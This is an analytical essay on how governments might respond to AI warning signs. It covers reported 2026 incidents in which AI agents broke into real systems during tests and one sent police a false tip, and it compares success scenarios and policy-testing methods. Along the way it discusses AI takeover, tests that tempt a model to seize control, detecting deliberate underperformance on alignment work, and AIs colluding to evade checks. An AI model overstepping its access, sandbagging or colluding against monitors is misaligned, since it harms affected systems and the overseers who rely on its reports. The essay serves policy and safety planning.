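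We shouldn't expect AI to be as easy to regulate as CFCs. CFCs were worth billions of dollars, and European governments defended them. Benedick's team even found an official negotiating instruction drafted on a French manufacturer's letterhead. But manufacturers could eventually replace CFCs with other chemicals and go on selling refrigerators, while a company or an army that gives up a more capable AI has no obvious substitute for it.

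### Nuclear near misses

The world has responded less thoroughly to its narrow escapes from nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, dissuaded him.

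The two governments set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", in 1963, because their leaders' messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. That August they and Britain also agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both measures were useful, but the test agreement allowed underground tests, and neither measure restricted the production of weapons. The number of warheads in the world more than doubled after the crisis, to about 70,000 in 1986. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricted development, but mainly in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

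The submarine incident could not have prompted any of these fixes, because Arkhipov's role was not widely known until 2002. Leaders fixed the flaws they had noticed, but secrecy hid one of the worst moments from almost everyone who might have learned from it.

People can draw the wrong lesson even from well-known near misses. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, says that political and military leaders have long acknowledged that luck helped avoid nuclear war, but that scholars have not accounted for it. He thinks this omission encourages overconfidence about how far anyone can control a nuclear crisis. People who believe that skilful leaders resolved one crisis will trust leaders to manage another.

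The record since 1962 can't show how much luck contributed to avoiding nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would have had a 53% chance of avoiding one between 1962 and 2026. If it were 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 94%. Sixty-four years without nuclear war are therefore less than twice as likely at the lower annual risk, even though that risk is ten times smaller.

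### The incidents of 2026

AI companies reported a series of accidents in 2026. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

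Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police complained that they did not hear about it for two months. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

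These accidents met some of the conditions unusually well. They did little damage, and there was no doubt that AI was responsible, because the developers said so themselves. But they hardly affected anyone's daily life, and the public learned of them only when companies noticed and disclosed them, often months later. Whether governments get a timely warning therefore depends partly on luck. They could rely less on luck by requiring companies to report accidents promptly.

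### What people said and what became binding

The incidents came in a year when many people in the industry were calling for restraint. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

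In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal requirements for frontier companies. They would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one. These proposals concern development, but they are not law, and Amodei opposes a general pause. In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

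Proposed AI bills vary greatly in strength. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a ban. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

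The US government used binding powers over AI models in 2026, but not in response to these disclosures. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. All of this happened before the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure of its incidents, and it concerned access to finished models, not how companies train them.

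The Federal Trade Commission's action is more closely connected to the accidents. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The companies have to answer, but the commission is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices towards consumers. It could punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but it is much less clear that it could stop a company from training a dangerous model if the company told the truth about it.

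Some binding limits on AI's growth came from voters with concerns other than AI's dangers. On 3 November, Americans voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. If these measures slow the most dangerous AI development, they will do so by luck. But companies can build elsewhere, so the effect may be small.

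A lack of public concern doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Warning shots*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, similarly argues that people don't have to see a catastrophe to understand the danger. Fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about ozone depletion around the time the US ratified the Montreal Protocol. But the US already had a treaty to ratify, and there is no comparable agreement on AI.

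### How to tell whether the warnings worked

So far the incidents of 2026 have led to more discussion than legislation. They have prompted investigations and some changes inside companies. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These changes matter, but a company can reverse them when they become expensive. It is hard to tell how much of the political response the accidents caused, because AI was also becoming more capable and employees were speaking out partly for other reasons.

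The warnings will have worked if governments adopt binding rules on development that they would probably not have adopted otherwise. A law might require companies to report serious incidents within days, admit inspectors while a model is in training and stop training when a regulator orders it. The clearest evidence would be a government using such a law to halt a training run that a company wanted to continue. A narrower law could still be progress if, like the Montreal Protocol, it included a way to tighten its rules as the evidence improved.

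These warnings will have failed if a more serious accident of the same kind happens while the only safeguards are still company promises. They could also fail less obviously, if governments banned agents from official websites or delayed the release of new models and then took no further action. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, so rules that cover only releases would not address the danger from models used internally.

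Governments may not have long to respond. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole was published, and it came into force 16 months later. If the Hugging Face break-in led to a treaty at the same pace, countries would sign it in November 2028, after Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence, and it would take effect in March 2030.

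## Success stories as a way to find what needs doing

Governments acted quickly on the ozone hole partly because they already had a treaty they could strengthen. If an AI accident creates similar political will, the people who want to act on it will need rules, tests and inspection methods that may take years to develop. They can't prepare everything, so they have to guess what a good outcome will require. One way to guess more carefully is to imagine that things went well and work out what must have happened first.

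### Working backwards from a good outcome

The planner starts with the outcome and asks what must have been true just before it, then before that, and so on back to the present. The outcome might be a world in 2040 in which nobody has released disastrous AI. Perhaps a developer tried to train a dangerous system and a regulator stopped it. The regulator must then have learned of the training while it was happening, so inspectors must have been able to enter data centres and tell what the chips were doing. The planner has then found a task that engineers could start tomorrow, which is to improve the methods for these inspections.

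Most steps in a success story could have come about in more than one way. For example, the regulator might never have had to stop anyone from building unsafe AI, because safe AI was also the cheapest kind to build. The result is a tree of possible histories, and a task that appears on many branches is a good choice when the planner doesn't know which branch the world will follow. Some branches depend on a step that nobody can bring about, such as alignment turning out to be easy, and these show the planner where the story relies on luck.

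Energy planners have worked like this since the oil shocks of the 1970s. According to Damsø, Christensen and Kjær's *Back to the Future* (2014), John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and credited Amory Lovins, who had analysed energy policy backwards from a desirable future. In Robinson's version, the planner sets objectives, turns them into specific targets and constraints, and describes the present system. The planner then lists the outside factors to take as given, builds scenarios that reach the targets, and studies their effects. Robinson thought backcasting had an advantage over forecasting because people's response to a forecast can make it obsolete at once, according to a passage quoted in Sustainability Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting*. For example, if a forecast of fuel shortages persuades everyone to save fuel, the shortages may never come.

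Damsø and colleagues applied a similar method to the Danish Region of Zealand, which has 17 municipalities. Their target was for the region to supply all its own energy from renewable sources by 2050. The region used 96 petajoules in 2008, and they expected demand to reach 187 by 2050 if nobody intervened. They estimated that local renewable sources could provide 129, so the region would have to avoid at least 58 petajoules of demand, just over half of the 112 they thought efficiency measures could save. Losses in converting energy from one form to another would raise the required savings. The region therefore could not reach the target by building wind turbines alone, and planners who started from the present might have taken years to notice this. But the region had little formal authority over energy, so municipalities, utilities and national agencies would have had to carry out the plan.

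Backcasting has a weakness in the step that matters most here, choosing what to do now. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) complain in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* that its links to present policy are often weak. Researchers have written much more about how to imagine a desirable future than about how to choose the first measures. Wilson and colleagues propose treating that choice as an ordinary decision, in which people list their objectives, think of several policies and compare how well each would do. They also note that backcasting doesn't address the uncertainty of the distant future. This is more serious for AI than it was for Zealand, where everyone knew that wind turbines worked, because nobody has yet shown that any alignment method works on a superintelligence.

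### Wei Dai's five stories

The cryptographer Wei Dai used success stories in 2019 to find out what AI safety researchers were trying to achieve. Many of them said they wanted to build "safe and efficient AIs", but they didn't all mean the same thing. He thought that asking how their work would contribute to a good outcome would make the differences clear. He credited Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, as the first to use the term "success story" in this way. Wei Dai described five that he had heard over the years:

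- In the Sovereign Singleton story, an autonomous superintelligence takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values.
- A Pivotal Tool is an AI that answers questions or carries out tasks. Its operators use it for one limited but decisive act, after which it stops and waits for instructions.
- A Corrigible Contender has no long-term preferences of its own. It acts on its users' short-term preferences and competes for resources and influence with other AIs, including any unaligned ones.
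- With an Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, the world powers agree to limit AI while researchers learn to build a very safe and capable version. Meanwhile, people use weaker, safer systems to cure diseases and solve other pressing problems.
- A Research Assistant helps a leading project to extend its lead, which can prepare the way for one of the other stories.

Wei Dai then compared what each story requires. The ratings are his own judgement, and he invited readers to dispute them.

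| Feature | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Interim Improver | Research Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Reliance on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Lead needed over competing AIs | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Can give up capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
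| Needs the world's powers to cooperate closely | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Only a few people have access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The row on giving up capability shows how a story can reveal what a line of research is for. A safety method might make an AI a fifth less capable. The operators of a Pivotal Tool could accept this because they already have a large lead and need the tool for only one act. The world powers in the Improver story could accept it because they have agreed to hold everyone back. But a Corrigible Contender would lose ground to rivals whose developers hadn't used the method. A researcher working on thorough methods that sacrifice this much capability is therefore counting on either a big lead or a treaty, perhaps without having thought about it. If neither seems likely, the researcher's time is probably better spent on methods that sacrifice less.

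Some research could contribute to more than one story. One reader thought the field was at such an early stage that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. Someone else partly agreed, but replied that a lot of research seemed to be done with a particular story in mind. For instance, work on safe oracles (AIs that only answer questions) seemed to be mainly for the Pivotal Tool.

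Even people who share a story can disagree about what it requires. Wei Dai took the Improver story from Shah, but Shah did not assume strong global coordination. He could imagine a world where safe AI was competitive enough to make coordination unnecessary, and another where dangerous AI was so easy to build that coordination was essential. Someone who wanted to help bring this story about would need to know which world they were in before deciding whether to work on treaties.

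The longest argument was about "reliance on human safety", by which Wei Dai meant how much a story depends on people being safe, or on working out how to make them safe. One commenter thought a Pivotal Tool should score low, because they imagined highly competent and careful people using it to shut down unsafe AI projects, which would prevent most of the trouble. Another participant replied that an AI which carries out tasks tempts its users for as long as they have it, and cited examples Wei Dai had given elsewhere. People might gain power faster than their moral judgement could develop, or ask for moral advice and get arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Another objection was that careful operators would only make human failings less likely to cause a problem, and the story would still rely just as much on people not having those failings. The first commenter said they couldn't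 settle the matter without a clearer definition of human safety. Someone also suggested lowering the Contender's score to medium.

Relying on something is different from expecting it to fail. A bridge relies on its cables however strong they are, and the Pivotal Tool story relies on its operators however good they are. But the commenter's complaint is also fair, because the definition combines competence, good intentions and resistance to manipulation, which people would work on in different ways. Until somebody separates them, a high score in this row doesn't identify a specific task.

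### Six scenarios and what would help them

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and four co-authors sketched six success scenarios. Wei Dai had classified success stories mainly by the kind of AI in them, but Hobbhahn and his co-authors described more of the politics. They gave no probabilities but said how plausible they found each scenario.

In the first scenario, alignment is much easier than expected. Models understand human values better as they improve, and they don't develop a strong tendency to seek influence. The authors compared this to parents, who usually look after their children even though the children have no power over them, and to elections, which keep governments roughly in line with voters. They considered the scenario unlikely and their own comparisons weak.

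The second scenario relies on many imperfect safeguards. Companies test their models thoroughly, regulators monitor the effects, and engineers can switch systems off. Models sometimes fool one test but never all of them. The authors found this more plausible than the first, but thought it could still fail if AIs improved faster than the safeguards or worked together to deceive people.

The third is the stock market crash that leads to strict regulation. They modelled it on nuclear power, which governments regulated heavily after several accidents. They thought it more likely than the first two but still somewhat unlikely, because AI would be so useful and a broad class of technologies is hard to regulate.

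The fourth scenario is "alignment by chance". Safety research produces no breakthrough, but the first transformative AI happens to do roughly what its operators intend. Safety researchers persuade the operators to use it to find a robust alignment method, which turns out to be cheap, so most developers adopt it voluntarily. Governments and companies enforce it on the rest. Unlike in the first scenario, alignment isn't easy in general, and the next system might have turned out badly. The authors considered this scenario unlikely because people would have to be lucky with the first AI and then prevent every release of an unaligned one.

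In the fifth scenario, the United States and China recognise a shared danger. Together with other powers, they restrict advanced AI, set up inspections and support joint research until it produces aligned systems. This works only if all the relevant powers are highly willing to cooperate and can restrain everyone else. The sixth is an "Apollo Project", in which training becomes too expensive for companies and governments take over. One government's project gets so far ahead that it can spend heavily on safety and persuade other countries to stop. The authors doubted that any country could get that far ahead, or that it would necessarily use its lead well.

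For each scenario they then looked for "catalysts", which are factors that could plausibly make it more likely.

| Scenario | Catalysts the authors singled out |
|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Fast technical progress |
| Many strategies combined | Benchmarks, fire alarms, auditing firms, red teams, contingency plans, norms, bounties, security clearances, whistleblower protection, transparency rules |
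| Accident and regulation | Lobbying, publicity, field building, auditing firms, red teams, benchmarks |
| Alignment by chance | Treaties, domestic laws, steering development towards safer kinds of AI |
| US–China cooperation | Treaties, control of computing, diplomacy |
| Apollo Project | Diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws |

Red teams, people who deliberately look for ways a system can fail, appear in three of the six scenarios. No other catalyst appears in more than two. This is a reason to favour red-teaming if you don't know which scenario is coming, but only a modest one, because the authors assigned the catalysts by judgement and didn't estimate how much any of them would help.

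In the row for alignment by chance, treaties and laws can't make the first AI aligned, but if it happens to be aligned, they can stop other developers from undoing that good outcome. Steering development could replace some of the luck with design. If some ways of building AI are easier to align, governments could fund those and discourage the rest.

The authors also listed ten variables that affect several scenarios, including how soon transformative AI arrives, how fast takeoff is, how many developers there are and how unequal their power is. Another is the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If most developers care mainly about profit and only a little about safety, they will adopt an alignment method only if it is cheap. A planner can use the variables to see when a scenario stops being realistic. For example, an agreement among five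 developers is much easier to reach than one among a hundred, so a plan that relies on agreement becomes less promising with each new competitor.

One reader objected that the authors had solved alignment in the first scenario but left out the politics. Bad people might build the first aligned AI, or well-meaning people might build it and have no idea what to do next. The reader thought a full success story should deal with both. The authors accepted the criticism and said they had left such problems out to keep the post short. That is understandable, but working backwards from a story that doesn't address who controls the AI won't produce any tasks for preventing a dictatorship.

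Another reader asked how stable these successes would be, since extinction is permanent but one aligned AI doesn't prevent somebody else from building an unaligned one. One author, who was very uncertain, expected a mixture of approaches that would never feel fully stable. Various countries and companies would control the technology and mostly follow some shared rules, as with nuclear weapons but worse. The author thought real stability would probably require either extremely strict controls that let only one party build AGI, or enough trust for several parties to build it together, and saw no realistic scenario that felt more stable than nuclear weapons do today. On that view, most of the six stories end too early, and the list of catalysts omits the work of keeping the peace afterwards.

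The authors also considered a scenario with a pivotal act, but left it out because they feared that including it would damage the reputation of the effective altruism community, to which they belonged. They therefore didn't choose their six stories on plausibility alone, and their table leaves out any tasks that matter only in the missing scenario.

### Karnofsky's company and its inspectors

Karnofsky made the exercise more concrete by nearcasting, which means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived soon in a world much like today's. Planners can then think about existing kinds of companies and training methods without guessing what politics will be like in 2040. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a hypothetical leading AI company, Magma, that could build transformative AI within a year, mainly by training models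 on human feedback about many kinds of task. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

Magma therefore faces the deployment problem. Karnofsky uses "action risk" for the danger from Magma's own AI and "inaction risk" for the danger from less careful rivals. Magma aims to build AI that is safe enough to use and powerful enough to reduce the danger from everyone else.

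His companion analysis of the deployment problem adds a monitoring body, the International AI Agency. It could range from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed agency, and its main asset is that governments normally follow its advice. Karnofsky divides what follows into three phases.

| Phase | What Magma does | What the monitoring body does |
|---|---|---|
| No AI is yet both transformative and aligned | Works on alignment, tests its models, prevents theft, makes deals with rivals to slow the race, publishes evidence of the danger | Tracks major projects, presses companies to improve safety and security, spreads safety methods |
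| Magma has such an AI, but others could still release a dangerous one | Uses its AI to improve alignment, fix security holes and detect rogue systems, and tries to stay ahead | Holds other developers to the best available safety methods and uses AI to check that they comply |
| The risk from misaligned AI is low everywhere | Helps people become more capable and wiser in how they use AI | Helps to broker peace between rival powers, if its mandate allows |

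If dangerous projects are about to succeed in either of the first two phases, the monitoring agency may ask governments to suppress them by any means necessary, including cyberattacks or a credible threat of military force. Karnofsky wants Magma and the agency to know beforehand which officials to approach and how. A badly handled warning might only convince a government to deploy its most advanced AI before its rivals do.

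Much of Magma's work in the first phase is testing, and some of the tests are specific enough to start designing. In one, Magma puts an AI in a virtual environment where it is supposed to help weaker AIs but could seize control instead. Magma promises to spend $10 million running the environment and then shut everything down, whatever the AI does. An AI that wants power has a reason to take it there, since it won't get another chance and Magma won't punish it. The test might therefore work even if the AI realises it is being tested, whereas that realisation is a problem for many of the evaluations of 2026. However, an AI that wants power might still behave well in the hope that a later AI would take over and reward it.

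Karnofsky also suggests taking AI-written code that has passed as safe and spending a hundred times the normal effort on checking it. If Magma found hidden problems, it should conclude that its methods weren't working and warn others, instead of just training the problem away. He would have AIs check one another's work too, and would give them different abilities and incentives so that they would find it hard to collude. People would still have to decide which AI was right when two of them disagreed, and they might not be able to.

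Karnofsky argued that if a monitoring body would be so useful, people should arguably have started preparing for it by 2022. They could work out how to track AI projects around the world and how to judge whether a system is dangerous. They could also train people to combine information from several companies and turn it into advice that governments would trust. He thought it was too early to push for a regulator. He also thought AI companies needed much better security, and legal arrangements for sharing safety information with trusted competitors without making it public, because the same information can often help people build more powerful AI.

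He was still uncertain, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%. He also admitted that the scenario was optimistic, since Magma and the agency are both competent, well-meaning and on good terms. This makes it easier to see what good actors could do, but it assumes a great deal of luck in the people involved.

Magma's lead may now be the least realistic part of the story. CA23 estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's lead would be less than a month, while Magma has at least six. If leads are that short, safety measures that take months would have to begin before anyone knows which company is ahead, or all the leading companies would have to delay together. A LessWrong response to Karnofsky's analysis had already proposed something similar, in which Magma would help other careful developers align their systems and the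 leading companies would agree to deploy whichever AI was best aligned, no matter who had built it. So the list of tasks changes a good deal if the planner stops assuming that one company has to stay in front.

Other researchers have used the nearcast to decide what to study. In the conference talk *the current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, the speaker describes the methods people would probably use if they tried to do a pretty good job fairly soon, and how these might fail. He then judges research directions by how much they would help in that situation. Shah (the Rohin Shah of Wei Dai's story), Irpan and colleagues (2025) take a related approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They state each assumption behind their plan and what it implies for their work, so a reader who rejects an assumption can see which part of the work is in doubt.

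Finding tasks may no longer be the main difficulty. Wiblin introduced an interview with Karnofsky by saying that AI safety work used to be mostly theorising or trying to make other people care, and that there was now a lot of useful, concrete work for people with all sorts of skills. If so, success stories would be more useful for choosing among tasks than for thinking of them.

### A worked example

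Alignment by chance is a good scenario to work through because luck plays an obvious part in it. In this scenario, every powerful system is aligned ten years after the first transformative AI. The steps below work backwards from that outcome.

| What must have happened | Luck or work? |
|---|---|
| Every developer adopted a reliable alignment method | Work, though much easier if the method happened to be cheap |
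| The first transformative AI helped researchers find that method | Luck that it could be found in time |
| The company had good evidence that this AI was really trying to help | Work |
| No one else released a dangerous AI in the meantime | Work, unless the company happened to have a long lead |
| The first transformative AI happened to be aligned | Luck |

One task is to find out whether an AI is doing its best at alignment research. OpenAI doubts that it could detect Astra deliberately underperforming. Testers could collect alignment problems that people have already solved but not published, along with equally hard problems from other fields. An AI that did well on everything except alignment might be holding back, or it might just be bad at alignment, so testers would have to compare it with models they had trained to hold back on purpose.

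Another task is to give researchers enough time. Legislators could draft a rule that lets a regulator delay the release of comparable systems while researchers use the first one to look for a method. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days might be a start, but only if it applied to every developer with a comparable system. The search could easily take longer than that.

The last task is to get everyone to adopt the method once it exists. A standards body could decide in advance what evidence a new method needs, who checks that evidence and how regulators make the method compulsory. The Montreal Protocol took 16 months to come into force after countries signed it, which could be far too slow here.

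If, for illustration, there is a 20% chance that both lucky steps go well, and each of the other three steps then has a 50% chance, the whole story has a 2.5% chance of coming true. Doing the three tasks well enough to raise each 50% to 80% would roughly quadruple that chance, to about 10%, but no amount of this work could raise it above 20%.

If the company were unlucky and the first AI were misaligned, the three tasks would not be equally useful. A rapid way to adopt new methods would achieve little until somebody had a method worth adopting, and a delay would help only if people used it well. The test of research effort might reveal the misalignment before the company handed its alignment research over to the AI.

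## Testing a policy by writing the story in which it works

A planner who works backwards from a good outcome can write down a step such as "every developer adopted the method" without asking why they all would. That is harder for someone telling the story forwards, because every government and company needs a reason for what it does next. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, turned this into a test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The group asks anyone proposing a policy for advanced AI to try writing a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better. It thinks many proposals would fail this test.

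### Two questions for the writer

The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Suppose two countries sign a treaty to slow AI down, although each would rather race. Both will look for ways to cheat, so the story has to show why they find none, or why cheating isn't worth it.

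One reader objected that governments don't reliably follow their interests, and cited President Trump's tariffs and export controls as decisions that seemed to come from ego or whim. The group accepts that people sometimes act against their interests, through ignorance or because they fail to coordinate, but it wants the writer to say so openly. A writer can still rescue a bad plan by making an opponent foolish at the right moment. The group also runs tabletop exercises, where each participant pursues the goals of a government or company and has no reason to help the writer reach the intended ending.

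Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is good. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint and cost estimates that a construction firm submits with its bid. A firm that supplies them may still not deserve the contract, but they make it easier for the client to spot an unrealistic bid.

To try the test on a current proposal, suppose a law requires Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and on day 60 a company's tests of its new model give an ambiguous result. The company has a strong incentive to call the result reassuring, because its American rivals will finish their waits within weeks and its Chinese rivals may not be waiting. The story goes well only if somebody outside the company can extend the wait and has decided beforehand what evidence would justify that. Amodei also proposes letting the government block risky training, which might be enough if officials knew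 what to look for.

### What the test can expose

Some proposals turn out to have very little content when someone tries to write the story in which they work. Many people would applaud the democratic, multinational development of AGI, but the story has to specify which countries take part, who votes, and what a country does after it loses a vote. A proposal without these details only expresses approval of democracy.

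A story can also show that an analogy is bad. When machines replaced workers in the past, new kinds of jobs appeared, so governments could reasonably offer retraining. If AI automates all office work, people can move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human being, but there may not be enough of these. AI systems doing robotics research may then automate the manual jobs too, whereas earlier machines could not also do the jobs that displaced workers moved to.

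People also pursue goals, such as beating China to AGI, without examining the consequences. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who imagines that America wins by a year and China's leaders respond with a crash programme. America then has millions of AGIs and twelve months to use them. It could try to sabotage the Chinese programme by hacking, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until the lead disappears. People who want to win the race should be able to say which of these they have in mind.

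Critics can look for optimistic assumptions by changing one part of the story at a time. They might ask what happens if alignment is much harder than the writer expects, if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or if AI takes so long to develop that China can build its own chip industry.

A policy may be sensible and still miss the main problem. The group's example is a law that makes AI companies strictly liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, the group's earlier forecast, a leading American company uses an AI called Agent-4 to do its research 50 times faster but doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the company continues, it may lose control of Agent-4, but if it stops, it gives up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit matters little to this decision, because no court will be able to hold the company liable after an AI takeover.

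Supporters of liability could reply that they mainly worry about people misusing AI, in which case the courts would still exist, or that liability is just one part of a larger package. The group accepts both replies. It suggests that supporters find a story in which liability does change the outcome, then ask how likely that story is and how much they had to contrive events to produce it.

### The inspectors' missing tools

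The group found an inconsistency while drafting a story about what the American government should do. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. It then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach without technology for checking what the other side was doing, and that much of this technology did not exist. The group went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, rather than assuming that somebody would invent it in time. It called the programme "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines.

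This made the story more consistent and changed what the group wanted governments to do immediately. Working backwards leads to the same task, but a story with dates also shows when work has to start. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), writes that the technology would take one or two years to get ready, and that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. For the two countries to sign a deal in 2029, engineers need to begin by 2027 or 2028, perhaps before most politicians see any need for it.

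### From a prediction to a recommendation

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to describe what would probably happen, and said that the story was not a recommendation or exhortation. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, without aiming for any particular one. They then wrote a second ending, "slowdown", to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

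That ending was hopeful mainly by comparison with extinction. The group later summarised *AI 2027* as predicting either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so even the better ending fails the standard that rules out lasting control by a few people. Because the writers were making a prediction, they also had to have companies and governments act as they plausibly would. The slowdown ending shows how the world might narrowly survive, but not what anyone should aim for.

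*AI 2027* became well known, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its sequel, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, appeared on 9 July 2026. Subtitled "Plan A", it describes what Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors think should happen. They recommend that governments adopt the plan but don't expect them to, and the story shows what they predict would happen if governments did. In the story, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

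### What happens in Plan A

In the late 2020s, a series of alarming advances convinces the American government that it can't control AI while the race continues. It can't slow down alone without letting China catch up, so the president proposes joint regulation. China agrees in 2029. Its leaders also worry about the technology, and since they are losing the race, an enforced tie would suit them.

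Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They start by accounting for chips. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed buyer. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors can use sales records to find many of the others. The authors estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The located chips then go to data centres that both sides can inspect.

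Each country also puts its data centres within the other's reach. The United States moves nearly all of its data centres to Mongolia, and China moves its to Canada. The chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the other country, which can also destroy the buildings if it detects cheating. The proposed name for this is mutually assured compute destruction. One reader doubted that Mongolia could generate enough electricity, and the reply was that the AI industry would need new power stations anyway and might as well build them there.

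Companies have to publish all their AI research, though not their trained models. Dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and outsiders can see what everyone is doing. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the countries decide what to regulate. Openness also gives companies less reason to look for better algorithms, since they can't keep them secret. The aim is for most progress to come from additional chips, which inspectors can count, unlike ideas.

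Development stops at first and resumes in January 2030, when the countries are confident that nobody can steal the models. From then on, a ceiling limits how capable an AI may be. Both countries raise it at the same time and rate, and the resulting AIs are available to everyone in the world. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox of 80,000 Hours that he wanted regular progress every year without an intelligence explosion, the runaway acceleration that could follow once AIs do the AI research.

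In the mid-2030s the countries pause AI development when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They keep these AIs in closely guarded data centres, where people and other AIs watch what they do, rather than rely on the AIs being aligned. The AIs work on alignment and almost everything else. The economy grows so fast that every American receives an annual dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

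Around 2040, people are very sure that the AIs are fully aligned and put them in charge of the nuclear weapons and of enforcing the deal. Human governments continue to make ordinary policy. The AIs begin to build superintelligence soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten explains that this timing is only for the sake of the narrative. If the AIs said they needed until 2100, people could safely wait.

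### Why the authors don't go slower

The authors think superintelligence is very dangerous, but they did not have the countries wait fifty years. They think a wait that long would be dangerous too, mainly because the deal might not last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If a deal on AI collapsed before anyone had used the extra time, the race would start again.

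Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports AI 2040's estimate that the agreement has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6.3% a year. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the agreement would have about a 4% chance of lasting fifty years.

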